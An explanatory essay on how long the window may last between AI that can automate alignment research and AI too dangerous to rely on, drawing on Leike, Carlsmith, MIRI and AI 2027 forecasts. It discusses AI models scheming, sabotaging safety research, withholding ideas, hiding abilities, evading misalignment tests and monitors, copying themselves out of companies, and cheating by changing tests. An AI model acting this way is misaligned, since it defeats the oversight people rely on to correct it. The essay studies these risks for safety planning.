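# How long the window is between automatable alignment research and dangerous AI

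## What the window is and why its length matters

Many plans for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe rely on AI systems to do most of the safety research. These plans can succeed only if AI becomes good enough at that research some time before it becomes too dangerous to use for it. The window is the time between those two dates. If it lasted several years, AI systems could do far more safety research than people have done so far. If it lasted two weeks, they might do less than people do in a year, and most knowledge about controlling AI would have to come from earlier human work.

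Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people supervising them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This fails where people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists several lines of work on that problem. Researchers build AI assistants that point out flaws a human judge would miss, which they call scalable oversight. They also search inside networks for the causes of bad behaviour, and train misaligned models on purpose to see whether their tests catch them. Much of this is ordinary experimental science. Some of it is what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls conceptual research, where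 no experiment or proof can settle a question and people can judge arguments only by thinking about them.

### The automation argument

Alignment researchers are few and slow, while a developer can run many copies of a capable model at once. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, calls handing a growing share of the research to AI agents "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. If the proposal works, human researchers today may be spending years on problems that AI agents will soon solve in days.

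Anthony DiGiovanni pressed this point in *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*. Some people dismiss research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) because aligned AI systems could do it later. DiGiovanni replied that the same reasoning should lower the value they place on human alignment research, since the leading plans delegate that to AI as well. Spelled out, the automation argument has four premises:

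1. AI systems will soon be able to do alignment research about as well as the best human researchers.
2. Once they can, they will do it far faster than the human field does.
3. People will be able to use them in this way for long enough to get most of the research done before AI becomes too dangerous to rely on.
4. The research that people would do now is mostly research that those systems could do then.

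The conclusion is that technical alignment work by humans now adds little. DiGiovanni did not go that far, and listed reasons to continue, including that people need practice at alignment research to recognise good work by an AI system.

Only premise 3 requires a window. Suppose AI systems become excellent alignment researchers and work a hundred times faster than the human field. If somebody builds an uncontrollable system four days later, the automated researchers will have added roughly one year of ordinary progress. That would be useful, but it would hardly make the previous decade of human work redundant.

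Bowkis and colleagues doubt another premise, that people could trust the output of automated alignment research, even if the AI agents weren't trying to sabotage it. Many alignment research tasks have no clear score, so agents could produce safety assessments that look convincing but are badly wrong. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, a long window is less useful than its length suggests.

### Two thresholds

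The window opens when AI reaches the opening threshold, the capability level at which it can do alignment research about as well as top human researchers. Carlsmith uses nearly the same milestone, but also requires that people can get the work out of the AI safely.

This is a higher standard than being useful in a laboratory. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* separates "pipeline automation", in which AI carries out a process that people designed, from "research automation", which covers the research process itself, including coming up with ideas. An agent that runs a fixed set of safety tests overnight is doing pipeline work. An automated alignment researcher proposes experiments, runs them and interprets the results with little human input. In March 2026, David Africa expected the gap between the two to last a while. In his middle scenario, people could hand over open-ended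 empirical machine-learning work by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle.

The window ends at the closing threshold, which is the capability level or outside event after which people can no longer automate alignment research safely or in time. A rival company releasing a dangerous system would be an outside event. Several capabilities could define the threshold, including deception and hacking, and the choice among them matters a good deal.

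Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* gives one explanation of why a ceiling exists. The strategy is to run many independent tests for misalignment on a system of roughly human-expert ability, and to rewind and repeat part of the system's training whenever a test detects a problem. Once systems reason much better than people, Anthropic thinks existing training methods would probably stop aligning them reliably, and the systems might find ways past the tests that no human tester would have thought of. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution and a co-author of the Bowkis paper, shares this concern. In June 2026, according to Reed's summary of an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Irving thought superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, and saw no compelling evidence that companies' alignment plans would keep working as AI went from human-level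 to superhuman.

AI may reach the closing threshold first, or both thresholds together, which would make ours a no-window world. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely in terms of raw ability, because an AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of expert alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. But this argument only addresses the order of the thresholds, so the window could still be as short as an afternoon. It also concerns what the AI could do, which may differ from what people can get it to do.

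Early guesses about the window's length varied widely. In a 2022 online discussion, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter expected five to ten years or more of useful alignment work from AI systems that were superhuman at it but not yet deceptive. Another gave roughly even odds that AI would overtake people at advancing AI before it delivered progress on alignment. The second commenter also said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI risk, thought any system smart enough to help with alignment would also be smart enough to be trying to kill its makers. The optimistic guess looks weaker now in one respect, because it started from the observation that language models showed no signs of deceptive misalignment. *Putting up Bumpers* cites several later experiments in which standard training methods produced models that tried to subvert human control.

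### When it opens and how long it stays open

Forecasts about AI often confuse timelines with takeoff speed. A timeline is a forecast of when a capability will arrive, which here means when the window opens. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and it largely determines how long the window stays open.

The window can open late and still be short. Suppose AI reaches the opening threshold only in 2036, then improves so fast that it passes the closing threshold two weeks later. In this case, timelines are long and takeoff is fast. Now suppose AI reaches the opening threshold in 2027 but takes two more years to become too dangerous to use. Automated researchers would have about fifty times longer to work in the second case, even though most people would find the 2036 date more reassuring.

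When a capability closes the window, its length depends on how far apart the thresholds lie and on how fast AI crosses the gap:

*length of the window = capability gap between the thresholds ÷ speed of AI progress across that gap*

The skills that open the window may also speed up AI progress, which would shorten the window. A system that can run alignment experiments can probably also run experiments on making AI more capable. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson suggested that progress in AI software might become about ten times faster once AI could fully automate AI research and development, unless bottlenecks such as diminishing returns prevented it. At that rate, a gap that would take five years at the old pace would take six months.

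Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2024, gave a reason to expect the window to last at least a few months. In Filan's 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he pointed out that the large training runs behind new models usually take months, so people could keep using the current system while its successor trained. A few months is a sensible minimum if the dangerous improvement has to come from a new large run, but the argument is much weaker if changing an existing model with less compute is enough. Leike himself called a fast takeoff "reasonably likely" and compared it with game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which improved markedly from one week to the next.

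### Counting research in field-years

A window's length says little without the pace of work inside it. A convenient unit is the field-year, the amount of research that today's human alignment field does in one year. The basic identity is then:

*research done in the window (in field-years) = length of the window (in years) × speed-up over today's field*

Six months of research at 20 times today's speed gives 0.5 × 20 = 10 field-years. Two weeks at the same speed gives 2/52 × 20, or about 0.8 field-years. To get 10 field-years out of two weeks, research would have to run at 260 times today's speed.

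The speed-up is unlikely to reach its full value on the first day. If it rose evenly from 1 to 20 over the six months, it would average 10.5 and produce a little over 5 field-years of research, about half of what a speed-up of 20 from the start would produce. A short window leaves little time to recover from a slow start.

Leike's interview contains the arithmetic for a speed-up of 20. He pictured AI taking over one type of task after another while people concentrate on whatever remains. If AI does a share *a* of the work and people's time is the only limit, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Automating half the work doubles output, and a factor of 20 requires automating 95 per cent. Leike wanted 99 or 99.9 per cent, for a hundredfold or thousandfold gain. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks left to people, and in alignment those may well be the conceptual ones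 that are hardest to check.

The formula also assumes that more labour always speeds up research. One commenter in the 2022 discussion warned of long serial dependencies, where one project needs the result of another before it can start. An experiment that needs three weeks of training can't be finished in a two-week window, however many AI agents are available.

It is harder to say how many field-years are enough, because nobody knows how much research alignment requires. Another participant in the 2022 discussion proposed that the progress made with AI help, before the danger arrives, should at least match all the progress made before then. Headcounts give a rough estimate of how long that would take. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced its first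 GPT model in 2018, and the number had grown sixfold by 2025. If the number grew evenly, those seven years contain about 2,450 researcher-years, or roughly four field-years at the 2025 size. Automated researchers working at 20 times today's speed would match that in about two and a half months, so a six-month window would pass the test comfortably and a two-week window would fail.

The calculation leaves out everything before 2018, and a researcher-year is a poor measure of insight. Its benchmark is also low, since matching past progress doesn't guarantee a solution. Still, it shows that the difference between a window of weeks and one of months can matter a lot.

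### Where the idea came from

Leike proposed the plan in 2022. He argued that people might never find a complete and permanent solution to alignment by themselves, and that they did not need to. They could aim for a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, and people would only have to recognise good proposals, which Leike thought was easier than inventing them.

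Leike assumed that AI would become useful for alignment research while people could still use it safely. But alignment experiments resemble other machine-learning experiments, so he saw a danger that by the time AI contributed much to alignment, it might already be automating the research that makes AI more powerful. He expected this automation to happen with or without his proposal.

OpenAI turned the idea into a programme on 5 July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and planned to start by building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then.

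Leike told Filan that the team planned to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher, to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026, and to solve the rest of the problem with its help by mid-2027. The plan allowed about a year for automated research. Leike accepted that superintelligence might come sooner, in which case the team would have to adapt. He was relaxed about capable models coming late, because the problem would be less urgent and the team would have more time. That reasoning holds only if dangerous AI is delayed along with useful AI. If models acquire dangerous skills on schedule but research skills late, the window becomes shorter or disappears.

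The team did not last long enough to test any of this. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported from half a dozen anonymous sources that the team never received close to the promised share and that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source said that nobody had ever told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

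The speed-up in the field-year identity depends on how many automated researchers a developer chooses to run and how many experiments it lets them run. Both use chips that the developer could otherwise use for its next model. A company could therefore have a capable automated researcher and a window of many months and still get little alignment research done.

Other companies have since taken up the plan. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether language models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up AI development. An August 2026 study on Anthropic's alignment blog cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 announcement for the idea.

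## Carlsmith's "sweet spot": which capability closes the window

People who agree about how fast AI is improving can still disagree about how long the window will last, because they disagree about which capability closes it. Someone who worries about an AI system seizing power may expect two years of useful research, while someone who thinks any good automated alignment researcher is already dangerous expects none.

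In *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, developers use AI to build more capable AI, which is better at building its successor. In the safety loop, people use AI systems they can already run safely to improve their safety methods, which lets them run more capable systems safely. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to stay ahead of the capabilities loop or to give people the means to restrain it. If safety research stays dependent on human labour while capabilities research does not, he expects people to lose control quickly, unless the problem turns out to be easy or developers hold back a great deal.

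Alignment research is only one part of the safety loop. AI could also help people evaluate risks, for example by forecasting the next model's capabilities. And it could help them restrain development, for example by designing ways for rival countries to check that the others are keeping an agreement.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is a range of capability in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get them to do the work. Within this range, they also have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken, which Carlsmith calls countermeasures.

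This means the upper edge can move. A model might be able to copy itself out of a company with poor computer security but not one with good security. If *o* is the capability level at which AI becomes radically useful for safety, and *d(k)* is the level at which it could disempower humanity despite countermeasures *k*, then the sweet spot runs from *o* to *d(k)* and exists only if *d(k)* is greater than *o*. Better countermeasures raise *d(k)*. Some apply inside the company, such as monitoring what its models do. Others protect the wider world, and Carlsmith's list includes software that AI has proved secure, tools that detect manipulation, and faster vaccine development.

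AI systems could do much of that work themselves, so early systems may widen the range in which people can safely use later ones. But Carlsmith doubts that countermeasures alone could contain a superintelligence. It is also risky to depend on a system that is harmless only because of countermeasures, since one failed precaution could put it outside the sweet spot.

The capability level at which the window opens also varies, because different kinds of safety work may have different sweet spots. Carlsmith suggests that AI might help with coordination between developers or governments before it can do expert alignment research. That help could leave more time for the harder research. If the ability to slow AI development is limited, the sweet spot is a natural time to use it.

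Carlsmith calls the region above the upper edge the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people are relying on them to choose not to. Automated alignment research can continue there, but only if people have good reason to trust the systems' motives. The danger within the zone is greater if there are many ways to take over, or if a few copies could do it without much coordination.

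One commenter on the essay objected to two simplifications. Carlsmith treats capability as a single quantity, although real systems are strong at some skills and weak at others, and draws the diagrams for a single developer, although humanity's survival depends on what every developer does. Carlsmith accepted both for the sake of a simple model. They still matter for the window, because a dangerous skill may arrive before the others, and one developer may stay carefully inside its sweet spot while another does not.

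### Five things that could close it

**AI able to disempower humanity.** Carlsmith himself ends the sweet spot here, because past this point a mistake about an AI system's motives could be irreversible, leaving no chance to learn from it. Safe automation ends gradually, since a system with one unlikely route to power is less dangerous than a system with many easy ones. People might not notice when AI reaches this point. Testers can measure some of the ingredients, such as hacking skill, but whether these add up to a successful takeover also depends on the world's defences. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, predicts that a superintelligent adversary would hide its full abilities until it could strike decisively. If so, developers would get no clear demonstration of those abilities before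 the takeover.

A scheming AI, which pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals, might do excellent work on making AI more capable and subtly bad work on making it safe. Carlsmith calls this differential sabotage. The AI might also withhold its best ideas. More automated research would then make people more confident without making them safer.

How much research scheming AIs could ruin depends on how well people can check it. In a follow-up essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith asks whether Einstein could have deliberately led physics astray while other physicists were watching for it. Einstein could certainly have kept relativity to himself, but convincing everybody of a false theory would have been harder because other people could run the experiments. Carlsmith therefore thinks people might still get useful experimental work out of suspected schemers. They would need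 to check the results robustly, make sure the systems weren't holding back, and close off other dangerous options such as escape. He calls this prospect frightening and wants it to be temporary, with the early research used to help rule out scheming in later systems.

Scheming is also the hardest of the five to observe, since a competent schemer looks like an aligned system. There may be early signs, because MIRI expects the first systems that plot against their evaluators to do it badly, but it worries that observers will conclude from their clumsiness that the behaviour is harmless. It also warns that training a model not to show dangerous thoughts may only teach it to hide them. Scheming also isn't really a capability level. A weak model might scheme and a stronger one might not, so this threshold could come before the opening threshold, long after it, or never.

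**Full automation of capabilities research** closes the window indirectly. An AI that can do all the research needed to build its successor need not be dangerous itself, but it speeds up capabilities progress until too little time remains for alignment research. People would automate this research gradually, one task at a time, although the acceleration might become steep near the end.

A company is well placed to notice this, because it can measure how much faster its own researchers work. Public benchmarks are a poorer guide. A popular one is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI completes successfully half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in a study on which Kwa was a lead author. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, he warns against reading too much into it. A horizon of ten hours does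 not mean that people can hand over every task shorter than that. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, and doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated.

Full automation mainly changes how fast AI crosses the gap, so it is not really a separate threshold that closes the window. It becomes decisive if the skills needed for alignment arrive much later than those needed for capabilities research, a possibility Carlsmith lists among his main practical worries.

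**AI that gives individuals catastrophic weapons.** A model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would be too dangerous to release. A company could still use it internally for alignment research, so this threshold is the weakest candidate for ending safe automation. Safe automation would end if somebody stole or published the model, or if an attack led governments to shut the work down. The risk of an attack grows with the number of people who have access, but an attack would end the window abruptly. Testers can measure in advance how much a model helps untrained people make such weapons, but they can't easily observe who intends to use that help. Some of Carlsmith's defences against rogue AI, such as disease surveillance and rapid diagnostics, would also work against human attackers.

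**A less careful rival reaching any of these.** A developer can stop at the edge of its own sweet spot, but MIRI points out that this does not stop incautious projects. According to *Stop AI Now*, how quickly rivals would catch up with American companies that paused depends on how hard the rivals are racing, how far behind they are, and how much they rely on copying. *Stop AI Now* puts the length of a one-sided pause at a few months, or a few years with luck. If rivals depend heavily on copying, they should slow down once the leader stops producing things to copy.

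The leader's advantage shrinks gradually, but its window could end suddenly if a rival loses control of a system. Public releases give some idea of how close a rival is, although its best model may be secret. A rival that is behind won't stay harmless for long, because with weaker countermeasures its systems become dangerous at a lower level of capability.

### The case that there is no window

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks any AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. His argument starts with how hard the problem is. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that today's kind of researchers, given a hundred years, would settle on a plausible-sounding non-solution, and everyone would then die. If he is right, an automated researcher that only matches the best people would also fail, so people would need an AI that surpasses them.

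Such a system would have to understand AI design, human psychology, computer security and how AI could defeat its makers, which is also the knowledge an AI would need to defeat them. MIRI adds that solving problems over long periods is nearly the same as pursuing goals persistently, and that developers don't know how to give an AI the right goals. Experiments on weaker systems may not help much, because MIRI expects many of the problems of superintelligence to appear only at capability levels where failure is fatal. A system with no chance of taking over may also behave quite differently from one that has a chance.

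People would also have to judge the AI's answers. Yudkowsky notes that he and Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, disagreed about alignment for ten years while onlookers failed to work out who was right. An AI's answers could be even harder to judge because the AI, unlike these two researchers, might be dishonest.

On this view, AI labour becomes useful only after people have done the alignment work it was meant to help with. Progress therefore has to come from humans, perhaps enhanced ones. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders thought in early 2024 that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability, and should first find ways to make some humans smarter. That would take time, which is one reason to want a long worldwide halt. MIRI has shifted its own priorities from technical alignment research to policy and communications.

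Carlsmith says that, in terms of raw ability, an AI dangerous enough to take over would be useful for alignment research. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument that an AI useful for that research would already be dangerous. If both are right, the two thresholds coincide and there is no window.

Carlsmith's other replies are stronger. He argues that the first automated researcher only has to work safely at the level of top human experts, rather than align a superintelligence in one step. Building such a researcher should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence and is probably much easier. He also questions whether every AI capable of serious science would scheme. If such systems arrive soon, they may resemble today's models, which he thought in 2025 were very unlikely to be scheming. An individual system could also work on limited, short tasks without having long-term goals of its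 own. The alternative, enhancing humans, would probably take so long that people would have to restrain AI development for an extended period, which Carlsmith doubts they can manage.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes a passage from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They write that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem, and that an honest one would admit it. If they are right, there could still be a window as defined by the abilities of top human researchers. People might have safe, expert-level AI for months and still not solve the problem with it. The dispute is then about whether expert-level research is enough, as well as whether it is safe.

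*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* answers that people may only need systems they can trust with research tasks that take a human expert a year. Those systems could build slightly more capable ones that people can trust with two-year tasks, and so on. No system would ever have to align one vastly smarter than itself. In the post's example, 10,000 copies of an excellent researcher work at ten times human speed. In three months they would do 25,000 researcher-years of work, about ten times the field's rough total between 2018 and 2025.

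Volume alone won't persuade someone who thinks a century of human research would end in a mistake. A commenter on the post also objected that its first step assumes what is in dispute. Claude, Anthropic's model, still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where people can at least check whether it changed the tests. Checking whether a year of alignment research has made an AI more trustworthy is much harder. This objection seems more serious, since a chain of successors is only as good as its first system. But it depends on whether people can check the work, so the no-window case is persuasive for conceptual work that nobody can test and much less persuasive for experiments that other researchers can repeat.

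### Are useful skills outrunning dangerous ones?

In an online discussion, Kwa thought current evidence mostly ruled out the no-window view, in which AI becomes seriously dangerous before it speeds up research much. Another participant thought this was the most likely outcome and didn't see how current evidence could bear on it. Today's systems may be harmless, but that is little evidence about a system that could double the speed of research on aligning superintelligence.

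Kwa replied that AI was improving at programming and mathematics faster than its behaviour was getting worse, for example in how often it cheated on tasks, and faster than it was improving at covert sabotage. For AI to be seriously dangerous by the time it doubled the speed of research, both its misbehaviour and its ability to sabotage would have to increase suddenly. Nobody had found that misalignment regularly worsened as models became more capable.

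Kwa qualified this by saying that good tests of alignment did not exist, that benchmarks for research taste (the judgement to choose promising questions) were poor, and that developers might soon build models that reason in a form people cannot read. He would change his mind if research taste stagnated while misbehaviour became more frequent or more serious. Another commenter suggested that creativity and misalignment might arrive together, in which case a gap between the trends for routine skills would offer little reassurance.

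The argument is decent evidence that people can get some research help before scheming closes the window, but not that they can get an automated alignment researcher, which is the threshold for opening it. Doubling the speed of research may take automating only half of it, whereas an automated alignment researcher does nearly all of it, and the trends could easily change between those two levels. The trends also don't cover a careless rival, or a system that becomes able to disempower humanity without having misbehaved before.

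### One forecast, several windows

An example shows how much the choice of closing threshold matters. Suppose the window opens when AI can do tasks that take a person a month, and that this task length doubles every six months, close to the long-run trend of six to seven months that Kwa reports. The level for each threshold is invented. The rival is six months behind the leader, and because its countermeasures are weak, its systems can disempower humanity at a lower capability level than the leader's could. In the last column, each developer progresses four times as fast once its AI fully automates capabilities research.

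| What closes the window | Task length at which it happens | Window with steady progress | Window with faster progress after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives individuals catastrophic weapons | half a month | none | none |
| AI fully automates capabilities research | 2 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| AI schemes and spoils the research | 4 months | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| The rival's AI can disempower humanity | 4 months | 18 months | 13.5 months |
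| The leader's AI can disempower humanity | 16 months | 24 months | 10.5 months |

With steady progress, the rival's system becomes able to disempower humanity six months before the leader's does. With faster progress, the leader's system reaches that point first, because the leader automates its research earlier and extends its lead. A policy that deals only with rivals would help in the first case, but in the second it would miss the earlier danger from the leader's system.

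Countermeasures also add less time when progress is fast. Suppose the leader improves its precautions enough to raise its own limit by two doublings, from 16-month tasks to 64-month tasks. This adds a year before its own system becomes too dangerous if progress is steady, but only three months if progress is faster. Even with steady progress, the rival would still close the window at 18 months.

Real forecasts are uncertain about the shape of the curve as well as the levels. Kwa points out that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing a single parameter can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. The parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and there is little data for setting it. If later doublings are easier, AI would reach the opening threshold sooner and cross the gap to the closing threshold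 faster, so an early window would probably be short.

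## AI 2027 and later takeoff forecasts: the window in months

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to put dates on these thresholds. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and builds superintelligence before the year ends. The story moves faster than its authors' median forecasts, though most of them thought the single most likely dates were close to the story's. The length of the takeoff comes from a separate calculation in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimates how many months would pass before each later milestone.

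### From coder to superintelligence in about a year

A superhuman coder does the programming for AI research as well as an AI company's best engineer, but 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. People still decide which experiments are worth running. A superhuman AI researcher also makes those decisions as well as the best human would. A superintelligent AI researcher is much better than the best human: if the company's best researcher is worth four of its median ones, this system is worth sixteen of the best. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

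| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Date in the AI 2027 story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | | December 2027 |

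Software here means algorithms and training data. The speed-up is how much faster a company's software progresses with AI than it would without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the computing power used for training would not grow, so every advance in the table has to come from better software.

AI 2027 first estimated how long people alone would need to cross each gap, with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips. It then simulated the same work with AI speeding it up more and more along the way. By its estimate, people alone would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. That would take nine months at 25 times normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. In the simulation, the speed-up climbs from 25 to 250 times, and the median is 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

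The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that it takes about ten years of human research, at the 2025 rate, to automate the company's median researcher, and five more to match its best. Total research therefore has to grow by half, from 10 years to 15. They defined the next gap as twice as large, so total research has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which adds the 19 years. The result is sensitive to the second guess. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the same rule would give 60 years.

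The speed-ups are also guesses. A superhuman coder might make programming 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and think about the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied together the gains they expected from concentrating chips on the most urgent project, running smaller experiments and catching bugs early. This gave a speed-up of 5.8 times, which they lowered to 5. For the superhuman AI researcher, the same method gave 417, which they rejected as too high. Two other methods, based on small surveys of researchers, gave 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. The agreement between those two figures is weaker support than it seems, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, which they based on answers from eight friends in the industry.

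Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement. Their ranges are also wide. They gave an 80 per cent chance that the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher would take between two weeks and 56 years.

### The window under two closing thresholds

The superhuman AI researcher is the milestone closest to the opening threshold, because a superhuman coder could run alignment experiments but would still need people to choose them. The match isn't exact, since Kokotajlo and Lifland also required many copies running at high speed. A slower system with the same skills could therefore open the window somewhat earlier. Alignment may also need skills that other AI research doesn't.

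If the window closes when AI becomes a superintelligent researcher, because people can then no longer judge its work, it lasts four months, from July to November 2027. If it stays open until artificial superintelligence, when AI could presumably overcome any precautions, it lasts nine months. The dates in the story give windows of three and four months, respectively. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median of one year for the first window.

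In this forecast, AI speeds up research so much that the four-month window contains as much AI research as people alone would do in 19 years. If alignment research sped up equally, the window would contain about 19 field-years of it, several times what the field produced between 2018 and 2025 on the rough count used earlier. On these assumptions, a faster takeoff would shorten the window without reducing the total, since the research needed to reach the closing threshold stays the same.

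This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal speed-up. If alignment research gained only a tenth as much, because it got fewer chips or because people had to check more of it, the four months would yield about two field-years. Because the speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold, roughly half of the research would also happen in the last month, when the AI systems doing it would most exceed their supervisors' abilities. People would still read the results, argue about them and decide what to do at normal human speed.

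### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The AI 2027 team moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier during 2026. *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a companion piece to AI 2027, predicts when the superhuman coder will arrive. Lifland lengthened his timelines in it about a month after publication, in response to feedback. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both calculations and put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

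*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened since and found measurable progress running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If that continued, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and windows of four and nine months would stretch to about six and fourteen. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delay. By July, however, newer data put the pace closer to 75 per cent.

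Meanwhile, their forecast dates for the Automated Coder, a system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, were moving earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough to reduce the task length he thought an Automated Coder would have to handle, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one.

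By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They also added a delay to their takeoff model, because a company usually has to train a new system before it can benefit from a better algorithm. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely. Leike had relied on the same delay in 2023 when he argued that the window should last at least a few months.

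The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 story on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

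All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They have also loosened the definition, so that a company roughly reaches this point when it would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. The authors give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. They therefore think AI could go from automating research to outperforming experts everywhere within a year, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which their AI 2040 plan describes.

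Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about two years closer in eight months, which suggests that it follows recent data closely and could move a long way again. The November methods also disagree. Extrapolating how much faster researchers say AI makes them gives mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. Extrapolating AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. These dates are all early, but they span more than a year, and the windows in question last only months.

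### Why each doubling may be faster or slower than the last

All these forecasts depend on what happens when AI improves its own software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Suppose doubling software capability lets a company do twice as much AI research with the same chips. That should bring the next doubling sooner. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling also takes more research. Takeoff accelerates if the amount of research the company can do grows faster than the amount each doubling requires.

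Let *T* be the time that the first doubling takes, and *f* the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. Then *n* doublings take:

*total time = T(1 − fⁿ) ÷ (1 − f)*

When *f* is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long and the total is simply *nT*. If *f* is 0.5, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Starting from a first doubling of four months, the totals are:

| Ratio *f* | Six doublings | Twelve doublings |
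|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.8 | 15 months | 19 months |
| 1 | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1.2 | 40 months | 158 months |

If six doublings separate the opening and closing thresholds, the window lasts from 8 to 40 months, depending on the row. The first doubling takes four months in every row, so someone watching it couldn't tell which row they were in.

The last column shows how much time Carlsmith's countermeasures would add to the window if they moved the closing threshold from six doublings to twelve. They would add about four days at a ratio of 0.5, two years at 1, and almost ten years at 1.2.

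The ratio depends on the returns to research effort, which economists and forecasters often write as *r*. Each time the total amount of research done so far doubles, AI's research labour doubles in value *r* times. If AI does all the research, and the pace of research rises in step with that labour, then:

*f = 2^(1/r − 1)*

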